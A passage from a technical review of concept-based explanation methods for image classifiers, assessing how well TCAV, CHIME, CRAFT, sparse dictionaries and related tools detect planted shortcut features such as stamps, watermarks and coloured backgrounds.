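ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it cannot detect wrong ones. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network with about a million parameters to translate the concepts back into activations, and that network can apparently do well with meaningless concepts. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly.

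With five concepts per class, none of the seven existing methods came close to a perfect score on an object-recognition task. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. Grobrugge's method, the successor to ACE that masks the rest of the image, had an error of 0.384. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, at about 0.88, were no better than the random explanation. CRAFT still led to the network's answer for 91 per cent of the images, so it may be useful to someone who only cares about the winning class. The formula also uses importances as weights in a sum, which some methods' importances were not designed to be. SURF covers only a network's final layer, whereas TCAV and ACE can also use earlier ones.

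SECA's ranked list has no rule for turning concepts into a prediction, so SURF doesn't apply to it. SECA's decision trees predict a class, so an auditor could measure how often they agree with the network on new photographs. But agreement would not rule out the false alarm in the stamp example. If the maps covered the stamp in most of the women's photographs, a tree that splits on "stamp" would match most of the network's answers, even though the network ignores the stamp. The same tree would disagree with the network on most photographs if the stamps were moved to the men.

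## Can causal analysis separate what the model uses from what merely accompanies it?

Causal methods are meant to rule out false alarms like the unused stamp, either by adjusting the counts in the concept table or by changing the images. CHIME, a successor to SECA, adjusts the counts.

### One object and its colour

Suppose a sample has 200 photographs of kitchen utensils, half of them knives. Of the knives, 80 are bronze, and of the other utensils, 20 are. A network recognises knives by their shape and ignores colour. It answers "dinner cutlery" for 90 per cent of the knives and 10 per cent of the rest:

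| | Bronze | Not bronze |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Other utensil | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The bottom row gives "bronze" a Cramér's V of 0.48, so SECA's association tests would list it as a strong concept. Within each of the upper rows, colour makes no difference. The knife is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the colour and the prediction and so creates a link between them. The usual remedy is to compare like with like and then average. With $X$ for the colour, $Z$ for the object and $Y$ for the prediction:

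$$\text{effect of } X = \sum_z P(Z=z)\,\big[P(Y \mid X=1, Z=z) - P(Y \mid X=0, Z=z)\big]$$

Here that is $0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0$, which is correct. But if every knife were bronze and no other object were, two of the four cells would be empty, leaving nothing to compare. A bias planted without exceptions, like the stamps in D1 to D4, creates this situation.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured how far association can stray from cause. They define the effect of a concept $C$ on a network $f$ as

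$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = E\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - E\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the image $I$ while leaving everything else unchanged, rather than selecting images that already contain it. Statisticians call this difference the average causal effect. The researchers could compute it exactly for images they had made themselves. In one set, the network had to distinguish horizontal bars, 90 per cent of which were red, from vertical bars, 90 per cent of which were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars had no effect on its answers. But TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

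They repeated this with other proportions, and with an object pasted onto photographs of bathrooms and showers:

| Planted feature | Share of each class that has it | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

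The "observed difference" compares the network's average score on images with and without the feature. When the classes are equally large and half the images have the feature, this difference roughly equals Cramér's V. SECA would therefore rate the red bar at roughly 0.2 in the first row, at its cut-off, although the colour has no effect. At 90 and 10 per cent, it would rate the bar at about 0.8. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the object.

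### How CHIME adjusts the counts

*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) starts much as SECA does. SmoothGrad highlights regions of each image, and one crowd worker per image describes them, giving the name, colour and shape of each object or its parts. The tool suggests words as the worker types, a feature Soilis had avoided for fear of steering people.

CHIME then draws a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, in one of two ways. The first uses a template based on common sense. An object brings its colour and shape with it, and all three may influence the prediction, so arrows run from the object to its colour and shape, and from all three to the predicted class. The second, pairwise discovery, takes two columns at a time and infers the direction of the arrow by comparing how much the rescaled values of each column vary with respect to the other.

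The graph determines what to adjust for. With $O$ for the object and $K$ for its colour, CHIME fits two linear equations:

$$Y = aO + bK + \xi_1, \qquad K = cO + \xi_2$$

The $\xi$ terms stand for everything the equations leave out. To estimate the effect of the colour, CHIME includes the object, because the object is a confounder. To estimate the total effect of the object, it leaves the colour out, because the colour is one of the routes by which the object acts. The object's direct effect is $a$ and its indirect effect through colour is $bc$, so the share that colour carries is

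$$\frac{\text{indirect}}{\text{direct} + \text{indirect}} = \frac{bc}{a + bc}$$

For the network that ignores colour, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, so the share is 0. Suppose a second network answers "dinner cutlery" for 90 per cent of bronze things and 10 per cent of others, whatever their shape. Then $a = 0$, $b = 0.8$ and $c = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A knife raises the chance of that answer by 0.48, entirely because of its colour. An auditor who saw only the 0.48 would think the network recognises knives.

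### Kitchen utensils on coloured backgrounds

Biswas and colleagues tested CHIME on photographs of single utensils against plain backgrounds. They gave each class its own colours or shapes and added a few deliberately odd images as noise. They fine-tuned two networks, Inception V3 and the much smaller SqueezeNet. Across this set and a second set of photographs of bees, ants and mantises, they collected 565 annotations of 275 images, which averages about two annotations per image and 46 images per class.

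These are the planted features and the five strongest concepts for Inception V3 with the template graph:

| Bias | Class | Planted | Top five concepts (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Dinner cutlery | black background, bronze cutlery | light bronze (0.74), black (0.32), knife (0.22), butter knife (0.20), brown (0.18) |
| Colour | Tea spoon | yellow background, silver spoon | teaspoon (0.62), green (0.46), yellow (0.43), spoon (0.39), bronze (0.22) |
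| Colour | Fish slice | green background, silver or black slice | spatula (0.48), blue (0.47), guitar keychain (0.40), gold (0.30), fish knife (0.22) |
| Shape | Dinner cutlery | rectangle | dark goldenrod (0.51), red (0.27), white (0.25), blue (0.18), knife (0.16) |
| Shape | Tea spoon | rectangle, circle | grey (0.25), khaki (0.20), rectangular (0.17), tablespoon (0.15), olive (0.15) |
| Shape | Fish slice | rectangle | steel (0.53), khaki (0.30), square (0.29), butter knife (0.22), beige (0.18) |

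CHIME clearly succeeds on dinner cutlery, ranking both planted colours at the top. The mediation analysis supports this result, since most of the effect of "butter knife" is mediated by bronze. For tea spoons, yellow appears but silver doesn't, and green ranks slightly higher than yellow. Green was the planted background for fish slices, so it may make the model less likely to predict tea spoons. The published list can't confirm this, because CHIME ranks effects by magnitude and the list doesn't give their direction.

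For fish slices, CHIME found neither the green background nor the silver or black of the utensil. It returned blue, one of the noise backgrounds. A rare colour can easily get a large effect. Suppose a third of the photographs show fish slices, and 5 per cent of all photographs have a blue background, all of them showing fish slices. If the network classifies every utensil correctly by shape, it predicts "fish slice" for all the blue images and for 30 per cent of the others, a difference of 0.70. Adjusting for the object should remove this difference, but only if workers name the object consistently, and the list for this class includes "spatula", "fish knife" and "guitar keychain".

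Green may be absent because the maps highlighted the utensil instead of the background, because the workers did not name the background, or because the network did not rely on it. Biswas and colleagues fine-tuned the networks long enough that they expected the networks to learn the biases, but this expectation is weaker evidence than a test with swapped backgrounds.

The shape results are weaker still. "Rectangular" is third for tea spoons and the similar "square" is third for fish slices, while dinner cutlery has no shape in its list. This test was unlikely to work because all three classes had the rectangle, so the shape couldn't distinguish them. Biswas and colleagues conclude that CHIME can uncover both kinds of bias, and colours more easily, but the table supports this only for three of the colours.

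### Two checks close to chance

Biswas and colleagues also checked whether the leading concepts were really causes. If they are, the network should classify images containing the top five concepts correctly more often than images containing the bottom five. The researchers report the percentage of images for which this held, averaged over different choices of concept:

| | Inception V3 | SqueezeNet |
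|---|---|---|
| Template graph | 43% | 57% |
| Pairwise discovery | 37.5% | 49.8% |

A random ranking should pass a comparison of its top and bottom about half the time, and three of the four averages are below that. The researchers suggest that Inception V3 may have used many concepts that nobody annotated. That is plausible, but it would also mean the explanation had missed them.

For the second check, they collected new pictures from the web and tested how well the explanations predicted the network's answers. The right class came first for 34 to 41 per cent of the pictures and among the first two for 68 to 74 per cent. With three classes, guessing would give 33 and 67 per cent, so nearly all of what they call a significant jump comes from allowing two guesses.

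The ranking of concepts also depended on the choice of graph. For Inception V3 on the utensils, the template and pairwise discovery often gave quite different rankings, and for dinner cutlery with the colour bias they put similar concepts in nearly opposite order. An auditor would need some reason beyond the data to trust one graph over the other.

### Why adjustment is not an experiment

The CHIME paper uses "intervention" to mean deleting arrows from the graph and reading off a regression coefficient. The method does not alter any photographs or run the network on new ones. The result is therefore an adjusted observation, which equals the causal effect only if the graph is right, the relations are roughly linear and the table contains every confounder. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that networks are highly non-linear and that the annotations may not include the concepts the network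 uses.

Goyal and colleagues had rejected this kind of adjustment for natural images three years earlier, because an analyst can hardly list everything that links a concept to the rest of a picture. In the stamp example, the analyst would have to adjust for hair, clothes and anything else the network uses. If the workers overlooked any cue, the stamp would still appear to have an effect. Adjusting for the person's actual gender wouldn't work either, because there are no stamped men to compare with unstamped ones.

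The concept table also depends partly on the network's prediction. SmoothGrad computes its map for the predicted class, so the prediction influences which regions the map highlights and which concepts workers name. But the template's arrows run only from concepts to the prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that causal methods assume different graphs. In one, concepts produce the image and the image produces the prediction, while in another the prediction depends on the image only through concept scores. CHIME's graph omits the image, although the image is the network's only input.

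### Editing one segment at a time

Hinns and Martens did change the images in the method that preceded their SATs, the Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) tables of *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. Each edit blurs one named segment, shifts its colour or has an image generator fill it in. If $c_x$ is the original prediction for image $x$, and $g(x, S)$ is the prediction after editing segment $S$, the score for a name $l$ is

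$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_x \sum_{S \text{ named } l} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x, S) \neq c_x\big]$$

This is a count of successful edits, which the published tables turn into percentages.

The simplest test used images of handwritten digits in which each digit from 0 to 9 had its own background colour. Changing the background to the next digit's colour changed the prediction every time, for all ten digits, which shows that the model was using colour to classify them.

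On BAR, a network scored 99.43 per cent on the training photographs and 21.41 per cent on test photographs with different settings, so it clearly depended on the setting. Among the edits that changed a "climbing" prediction, 46.2 per cent blurred rock and 11.7 per cent blurred trees. These are shares of the successful edits, so they favour large or common segments. For another action, presumably diving, the leading segment was water, with only two successful edits. This doesn't show that the network ignored water, because, as Hinns and Martens note, blurring may hardly change still water.

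They also planted a watermark in 10 per cent of the horse photographs used to train a network that told horses from zebras. The result depends on what one divides by:

| Segment | Share of all images in which editing it changed the prediction | Share of detected segments whose editing changed the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | under 1% | 23.8% |
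| Rock | under 1% | 21.7% |

Watermarks appeared in only 5 per cent of all the images, and 24.5 per cent of 5 per cent is 1.2 per cent, so the two figures agree. The second column handles rare features much better than the first. But the watermark leads the banner, which the researchers hadn't planted, by less than a percentage point. As in their later SAT experiment, the researchers set the segmentation software to look for watermarks, which aren't on the standard list of 133 object names they used for the other segments.

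### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Editing one segment at a time misses a cue when another cue in the image produces the same prediction. Suppose a network predicts "ambulance" for any image with a cross or a flashing light, and a photograph has both. Removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither would appear in a CoF table, even though either is sufficient for the prediction.

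Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, treat necessity and sufficiency as relations between sets. A concept is necessary for "dog" if every image the network classifies as a dog has the concept, and sufficient if every image with the concept is classified as a dog. They also define one relation for a concept and a class that never occur together, and another for when every image has at least one of the two. To detect a concept, they retrain the network's later layers on examples of it. When they tested images of cats and dogs with captions that always named the animal, they found the caption "dog" to be 98 per cent necessary for the class. They found no clear relation when the captions were random.

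They didn't edit individual images, so the result depends on the sample. If every dog in it has the right caption, the caption will appear necessary even for a network that can't use it. For a comparison with TCAV, they used cats and dogs with both captions, which breaks the link between caption and class and makes the result much stronger evidence. The caption "cat" and the class "dog" then excluded each other almost completely, as they should. Yet the directional derivatives that TCAV relies on were positive for every image, as if a "cat" caption made "dog" more likely.

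*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when the method erases every other concept. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, meaning that the set no longer has this effect if any concept is left out. For the ambulance, {cross} and {light} are both abductive explanations, and {cross, light} is the only contrastive one.

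The method erases concepts from the network's internal activations rather than from the image's pixels. It translates the activations into those of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, where a written phrase is enough to find a concept's direction. It then removes the components along the directions of the erased concepts, translates the activations back and runs the final layers to get a new prediction. This requires concepts to correspond to linear directions and the translation to be accurate. In practice, erasing one concept can also change the strength of others.

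A vocabulary of 300 concepts has $2^{300}$ possible sets, so Canizales and colleagues also assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the network's answer from the original to another, which means one check per candidate set is enough. They report evidence for this assumption, but a network that relied on the stamps in D3 would violate it. In D3, a stamp with both a time and a city means "woman", and so does a stamp with neither. Erasing both leaves the answer at "woman", so the method would classify both as unnecessary, but restoring only the time would switch the answer to "man". The contrastive search would still find the bias, because erasing either one alone changes the prediction.

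The method finds hundreds or thousands of explanations, but in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer covered all the images. "Harbour" was a sufficient explanation for many correctly classified ship images, which suggests reliance on the background. Other leading explanations are harder to believe. "Fairy" and "coal" each explained satellite images of annual crops, and one explanation for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues had a language model judge which concepts were relevant, and they treat irrelevant ones as signs of spurious reasoning. Irrelevant concepts could equally result from a poor translation into CLIP, a possibility the researchers raise for one of their networks. A planted bias would help distinguish these two causes, but their main experiments don't include one.

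### Generating the face that might have been

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine a causal graph with edited images. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency. For a network that judges whether a face is young, the probability for grey hair is

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{do(\text{grey}=1)} = \text{old} \;\big|\; \text{grey}=0,\ \hat{Y} = \text{young}\big)$$

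One causal measure is the probability that giving grey hair to someone the network calls young would make the network call them old. StarGAN, an image generator, produces the altered face. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the probability was 0.318 for grey hair and 0.002 for glasses. Grey hair mattered more for men (0.580) than for women (0.181).

A second network judged attractiveness. For young women it had rated unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 but were sufficient to change the answer in only 3.4 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things, since a small push towards a different answer may not be enough to change it. Bjøru and colleagues also suspect that other features accompanying arched eyebrows inflated the TCAV score.

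The graph determines what else changes along with the concept. Adding makeup had a probability of 0.353 when everything else stayed fixed, and 0.410 when the graph allowed makeup to alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. The higher figure describes what would happen if a person put on makeup. An auditor looking for a shortcut would want the lower figure because it isolates the effect of the makeup. The researchers built the graph from correlations in the data and used a language model to help choose the direction of the arrows.

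The framework assumes that its listed concepts are independent of everything else in the image. The implementation breaks this assumption because it gives StarGAN the whole original photograph, concepts included, as the "everything else". The researchers relied on looking at samples to confirm that the original concept was gone. They concede that the grey-haired faces were poorer in quality, probably because the training data contained few of them, and that this may have contributed to a switch from "young" to "old". Adding stubble to women rated unattractive made the network call 13.9 per cent of them attractive. The network may really respond to stubble that way, but the result looks suspicious because StarGAN may have changed something else in the face.

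### When the edit itself changes the answer

Hinns and Martens write that their counterfactuals are always correct because the prediction did change, but the edit may have changed it for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking any small part of an image could make convolutional networks predict the wrong class. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask. Explanations by LIME, which depends on masking, became indistinguishable from random ones. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions of medical scans pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

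This makes the 24.5 per cent for the watermark hard to interpret by itself. If editing patches of the same size elsewhere in the same images changed the answer 20 per cent of the time, editing the watermark would have only slightly more effect than editing those patches.

Generated replacements look more natural than masks but can introduce other changes. When Hinns and Martens had the water around rowing boats replaced with grass, the prediction changed in about 70 per cent of cases. In one picture, the generator also altered the faces of the people on board and added text across the grass. Even a flawless replacement would have both removed water and added grass, and the network may have reacted to either.

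Generators also learn correlations from their training data, including the ones an auditor is trying to break. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that edits guided only by text can rely on these correlations, so even a minor edit can have unintended effects. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes fast methods that change hair colour and gender together when explaining a classifier for blond hair. If the prediction then changes, the auditor cannot tell which of the two changes caused it.

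An edit can also be informative when it changes an unexpected part of the image. Delzer and Bender show a picture that a program altered until a network changed its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". The program left the mouth as it was and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the network may be using the watermark as a shortcut.

A basic safeguard is to run the editing procedure without changing any concept, to see whether the prediction changes anyway. One erasure method that Canizales and colleagues tried failed this test on VGG19, often changing the prediction before it had erased anything, so they dropped it for that network. The same check would suit StarGAN, because Bjøru and colleagues warn that it maps every face to a standard "young" or "old", so a person close to the boundary may come out looking younger even when the label stays the same.

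Goyal and colleagues propose two similar checks for generators. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless dummy concept should have almost none. On coloured digits, their generator passed both, with an effect of 0.152 for the class (the maximum was about 0.2) and 0.003 for the dummy concept. They caution that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct, and their own results support this. On the bars with the 99 to 1 colour bias, where the true effect was 0.58, creating both versions of each picture from scratch gave an estimate of 0.59, but editing existing pictures, which is what an auditor would usually want to do, gave only 0.30.

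## Can methods without human labellers find a bias nobody has named?

TCAV and the editing methods can test a concept only after somebody has chosen it. Another approach is to search the network's activations for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. ACE did this by clustering image fragments, and most newer methods split the activations into parts instead.

### Splitting activations into parts

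If an image fragment shows both a husky's fur and the snow behind it, ACE has to put it in a single cluster. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, removed this restriction in 2023. They take the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, cut random square crops from them and record the crops' activations in a late layer. This gives a table $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller tables:

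$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a direction in the activations, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For example, a crop might be two parts fur and three parts snow. Since no entry can be negative, one concept can't cancel out another, which tends to make the concepts easier for people to recognise.

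To find out which concepts matter, Fel and colleagues multiply the amounts in $U$ by random numbers $M$ between 0 and 1 and run the rest of the network. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output $Y$ that would remain on average if all the other multipliers were fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\text{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

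Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except the $i$-th. The index includes effects that arise only in combination, so in principle it could detect the city names and times in D3, neither of which predicts the class alone.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could use the result. Participants saw pictures of huskies and wolves with a biased network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new pictures. These are their average scores over three sessions:

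| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6% |
| ACE | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts with heatmaps showing where they are | 94.5% |

CRAFT was given no information about the bias, so this is good evidence that its concepts can help people work out a rule. Most of its lead over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with heatmaps. On a harder task, predicting how a network tells red foxes from kit foxes, participants with CRAFT did worse than those without any explanation (52 against 60 per cent). The study included no unbiased network for comparison, so it can't show how often people would infer a bias that doesn't exist.

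The user also has to choose the number of concepts. Bianchi and colleagues, who study activation-based concepts, warn that changing this number can produce completely different directions, because adding a concept alters the earlier ones. Their method picks the number that gives the most coherent concepts and discards any concept whose patches are too dissimilar. They sample 500 images per class, assuming that very infrequent concepts are unlikely to matter much. This assumption is risky when searching for biases, since Yang and colleagues found that networks can learn a strong planted pattern from one to three images.

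### Thousands of directions instead of ten

CRAFT-style methods often use about ten concepts per class, which leaves little room for minor features. A sparse dictionary has more directions than the network's representation has dimensions but allows only a few to be active in each image:

$$\min_{\Omega,\, C} \lVert Z - C\,\Omega^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries per row of } C$$

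$Z$ contains the image representations, $\Omega$ the directions (called atoms) and $C$ the amounts of each atom. A small network called a sparse autoencoder usually learns the atoms. One public dictionary for CLIP has 6,144 atoms for representations of 768 numbers each.

A dictionary can reconstruct representations accurately even when its atoms mean little to a person. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder on image representations. All of them reconstructed the representations well, but their features were rather opaque by every interpretability measure.

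### From a direction to a name

Software usually names a direction by collecting the images that activate it most and matching them to a vocabulary, or by running a captioning model on them. *AnyBottle* (2026) contrasts this single pass, which takes little compute, with agents that run experiments on a concept before choosing a description. Such agents take too much compute to run on thousands of atoms, but they are practical for a handful.

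Automatic names can be as good as human ones. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a language model working only from captions did better than human participants at describing features and predicting when they would be active. But the images that activate a feature most may share several things, and software can name the wrong one, as people did with ACE's clusters. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* gives examples from the CLIP dictionary. Changing an atom automatically named "bin" altered the body of a railway car, and the atom named "tracks" represented a view down a receding track rather than rails in general, so a developer who acted on either name would collect the wrong photographs.

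*SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for models that combine images and text, starts with names instead. One model captions every image, and another picks out the objects, descriptions and settings in the captions. The method then merges synonyms and records which terms apply to each image. The resulting table closely resembles SECA's concept table, but it covers anything the captions mention, whether or not the model under test relies on it. It also misses anything the captions leave out, which could easily include a small stamp in a corner.

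### Learning from the network's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for biases in the network's mistakes. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds relies partly on the background. When it classifies a landbird as a waterbird, a false negative for the class "landbird", the bird is in the picture but the usual forest is probably missing, so correcting the mistake should add forest. When it classifies a waterbird as a landbird, a false positive for the same class, forest in the background probably caused the mistake, so correcting it should remove forest.

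The method first extracts concepts for each class in the same way as CRAFT. For every mistake, it then changes the activations $a$ in the direction that most quickly reduces the error, leaving the network's weights alone:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(h(a), y)$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the network, $y$ the true class, $L$ the loss (which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability) and $d$ the size of the step. The method sets negative activations to zero and works out which concepts are present before and after. With $I_k$ equal to 1 if concept $k$ is present and 0 otherwise, its bias score is

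$$S_k = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\underbrace{\text{mean}\,[I_k(a') - I_k(a)]}_{\text{false negatives}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}\,[I_k(a) - I_k(a')]}_{\text{false positives}}\Big)$$

These invented counts show how the score separates a background from a feature of the bird:

| Concept | Present in 40 false negatives, before and after | Present in 30 false positives, before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
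| bamboo | 4, then 38 | 27, then 3 | ½(0.85 + 0.80) = 0.83 |
| landbird's beak | 34, then 38 | 6, then 3 | ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10 |

The beak hardly changes because most of the misclassified landbirds already have it and most of the waterbirds don't. Vitry and colleagues flag any concept with a score above 0.55.

That threshold may be lenient. The researchers set $d$ to 20,000, having found that the score became more reliable with larger steps and then levelled off. They take the activations just before the final layer, where, with two classes, the gradient points in the same direction for every mistake of one kind. If a step that large swamps the original activations, nearly all corrected images end up with the same concepts, namely those that the final layer counts in favour of the true class. For such a concept,

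$$S_k \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P(\text{present} \mid \text{false negative}) + P(\text{present} \mid \text{false positive})\big)$$

A concept equally common in both kinds of mistake would then score 0.5. It would pass 0.55 if it were just over ten percentage points more common among the false positives.

### What the gradient method found

Vitry and colleagues tried the method on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task on CelebA was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the planted bias. In each training set, the bias matched the class for 95 per cent of the images.

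The Colored MNIST test also included a control model trained on digits with random colours. The biased networks scored 31.2 per cent on their worst combination of digit and colour, against 88.3 per cent for the control, so they had clearly learned the bias. When the method flagged a concept for a digit, the planted colour was consistently among the top five names automatically assigned to that concept. But in ten runs it never flagged the grey of the nines. It flagged between 2.7 and 5.7 concepts on average, depending on the colours in the images used for the audit. If those counts are per network, as they appear to be, it missed at least four of the ten planted colours in a typical run.

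The method also flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts in the control models. Vitry and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't report biases that aren't there, because these concepts were almost unrelated to colour and none scored above 0.7. However, an auditor using the recommended threshold of 0.55 would see one or two suspect concepts in a network without the planted bias.

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had names such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds, though some names, such as "damselfly" and "blue whale", were less apt. The researchers compared the presence of each concept with the true background, using a correlation whose absolute value equals Cramér's V for two yes/no variables. Among the statistically significant pairs, the average was 0.39 for flagged concepts and 0.15 for the others. On CelebA, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12, so the flagged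 concepts correlated only weakly with annotated gender.

To test whether the networks used the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from the activations, rescaled the result to its original length and let the network classify it. For comparison, they subtracted the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in per cent:

| Network | Unchanged | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
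|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST, biased audit images | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased audit images | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Colored MNIST control, biased audit images | 88.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |

Waterbirds provides the strongest evidence. Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points and overall accuracy from 82.1 to 86.4 per cent. The unchanged network did badly on its worst group, which suggests it had learned the bias. Not every network does. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test because the three large pretrained models it used did not seem to have learned the bias.

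The CelebA result is harder to interpret. The figure for random removal has a standard error of 17.9 points, so the difference of 8.4 points may be chance. One commonly flagged concept for the blond class showed long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think this concept may represent length rather than colour, which would make it a partial stand-in for gender, but blond hair is also what the network is supposed to detect. Removing concepts might also have made the network more likely to predict "blond", which would improve its results on blond men even if it relied on gender as much as before.

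On Colored MNIST, where the planted colours are known exactly, removing the flagged concepts lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group, and removing random concepts lowered it even more. The researchers suggest that the colour directions also carry information about the digit's shape. A repair can therefore fail even if the method has found the right bias, so accuracy after removal is an imperfect test of whether the method found it.

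The method received class labels but no information about the bias. But the researchers chose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold partly by using masks that show where the birds are in Waterbirds. They reused these settings on CelebA, which makes CelebA the fairer test of an unknown bias, and the results there were weaker. Neither dataset had a control model trained without the bias.

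A more basic limitation is that the method relies on the network's mistakes. SECA's stamped networks made at most about ten errors per 1,000 test photographs with the usual stamps, and few of those would be due to the stamps. The auditor would need photographs in which the stamps and classes don't match. Vitry and colleagues recommend targeted stress tests for networks that make few errors, but designing one is difficult without some idea of the bias.

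### Water jets and fireboats

DiDAE, the method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, looks for atoms that change a classifier's answer when it edits them. It doesn't need any mistakes. Its ranking procedure has four steps:

1. It fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's scores from the atoms in the dictionary. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining atoms are the candidates.
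2. For each image and candidate, it moves the amount of the atom to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, and checks whether the formula predicts a different answer.
3. If so, an image generator turns the edited representation back into a picture.
4. The real classifier labels the new picture. The edit counts as a verified flip if the answer changes and the new picture's representation confirms that the atom moved in the intended direction.

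The atoms with the most verified flips come first.

The researchers planted a bias using ImageNet photographs of fireboats and lifeboats. Many fireboats appear with jets of water, but a classifier trained on the natural photographs classified at least 99.6 per cent of new ones correctly, which left almost nothing to repair. They therefore trained a classifier only on fireboats for which the dictionary's water-jet atom was active and lifeboats for which it was not, 1,406 images in all. It scored 98.8 per cent on test images with a jet and 93.4 per cent on those without, so it had learned to some extent to use the jet as a shortcut.

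The water jet ranked first. The formula predicted 444 changed answers for it, the real classifier changed its answer in 109 of those cases, and 92 of these passed the final check. Checking the generated pictures made a large difference for another atom, automatically named "hertfordshire", which had the second-highest number of predicted changes (309) but only four verified flips.

To repair the classifier, the researchers added edited pictures to the training data with their original labels, so that an added jet no longer led the classifier to label a lifeboat as a fireboat. Accuracy on images without a jet rose to 98.1 per cent.

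The ranking was computed without information about which atom the researchers had used to plant the bias. But that atom came from the same dictionary, so the dictionary was certain to contain an atom for the bias. A hospital tag or a blurred background may have no atom of its own. The first author, who knew what the planted bias was, also decided which of the top directions were spurious. The researchers describe the water-jet result as a check of the ranking, not a discovery.

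The researchers didn't run the ranking on a control classifier trained on the unfiltered photographs. The water jet is a documented shortcut in the natural data too, so it might have ranked first for that classifier as well. A synthetic test gives some reassurance about false alarms. Each picture contained several three-digit numbers, and the network had to detect 128, with 713 as the planted bias. Those two numbers took the top two places among about 1,000 atoms, and no other atom had any verified flips. This was an easy case, because the researchers had trained the underlying representation to recognise these same numbers.

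Verified flips have a further weakness on photographs, because the final check confirms that the intended atom moved but not that everything else stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that many of their ImageNet edits were not minimal, and that the railway-track edits often changed the whole scene. In these cases, the classifier may have responded to something other than the named concept.

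Someone also has to decide whether a concept is a shortcut or a legitimate feature. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates this decision by flagging features that a model relies on for a class but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment. The method still requires knowing what an unbiased environment looks like.

### An agent that designs its own tests

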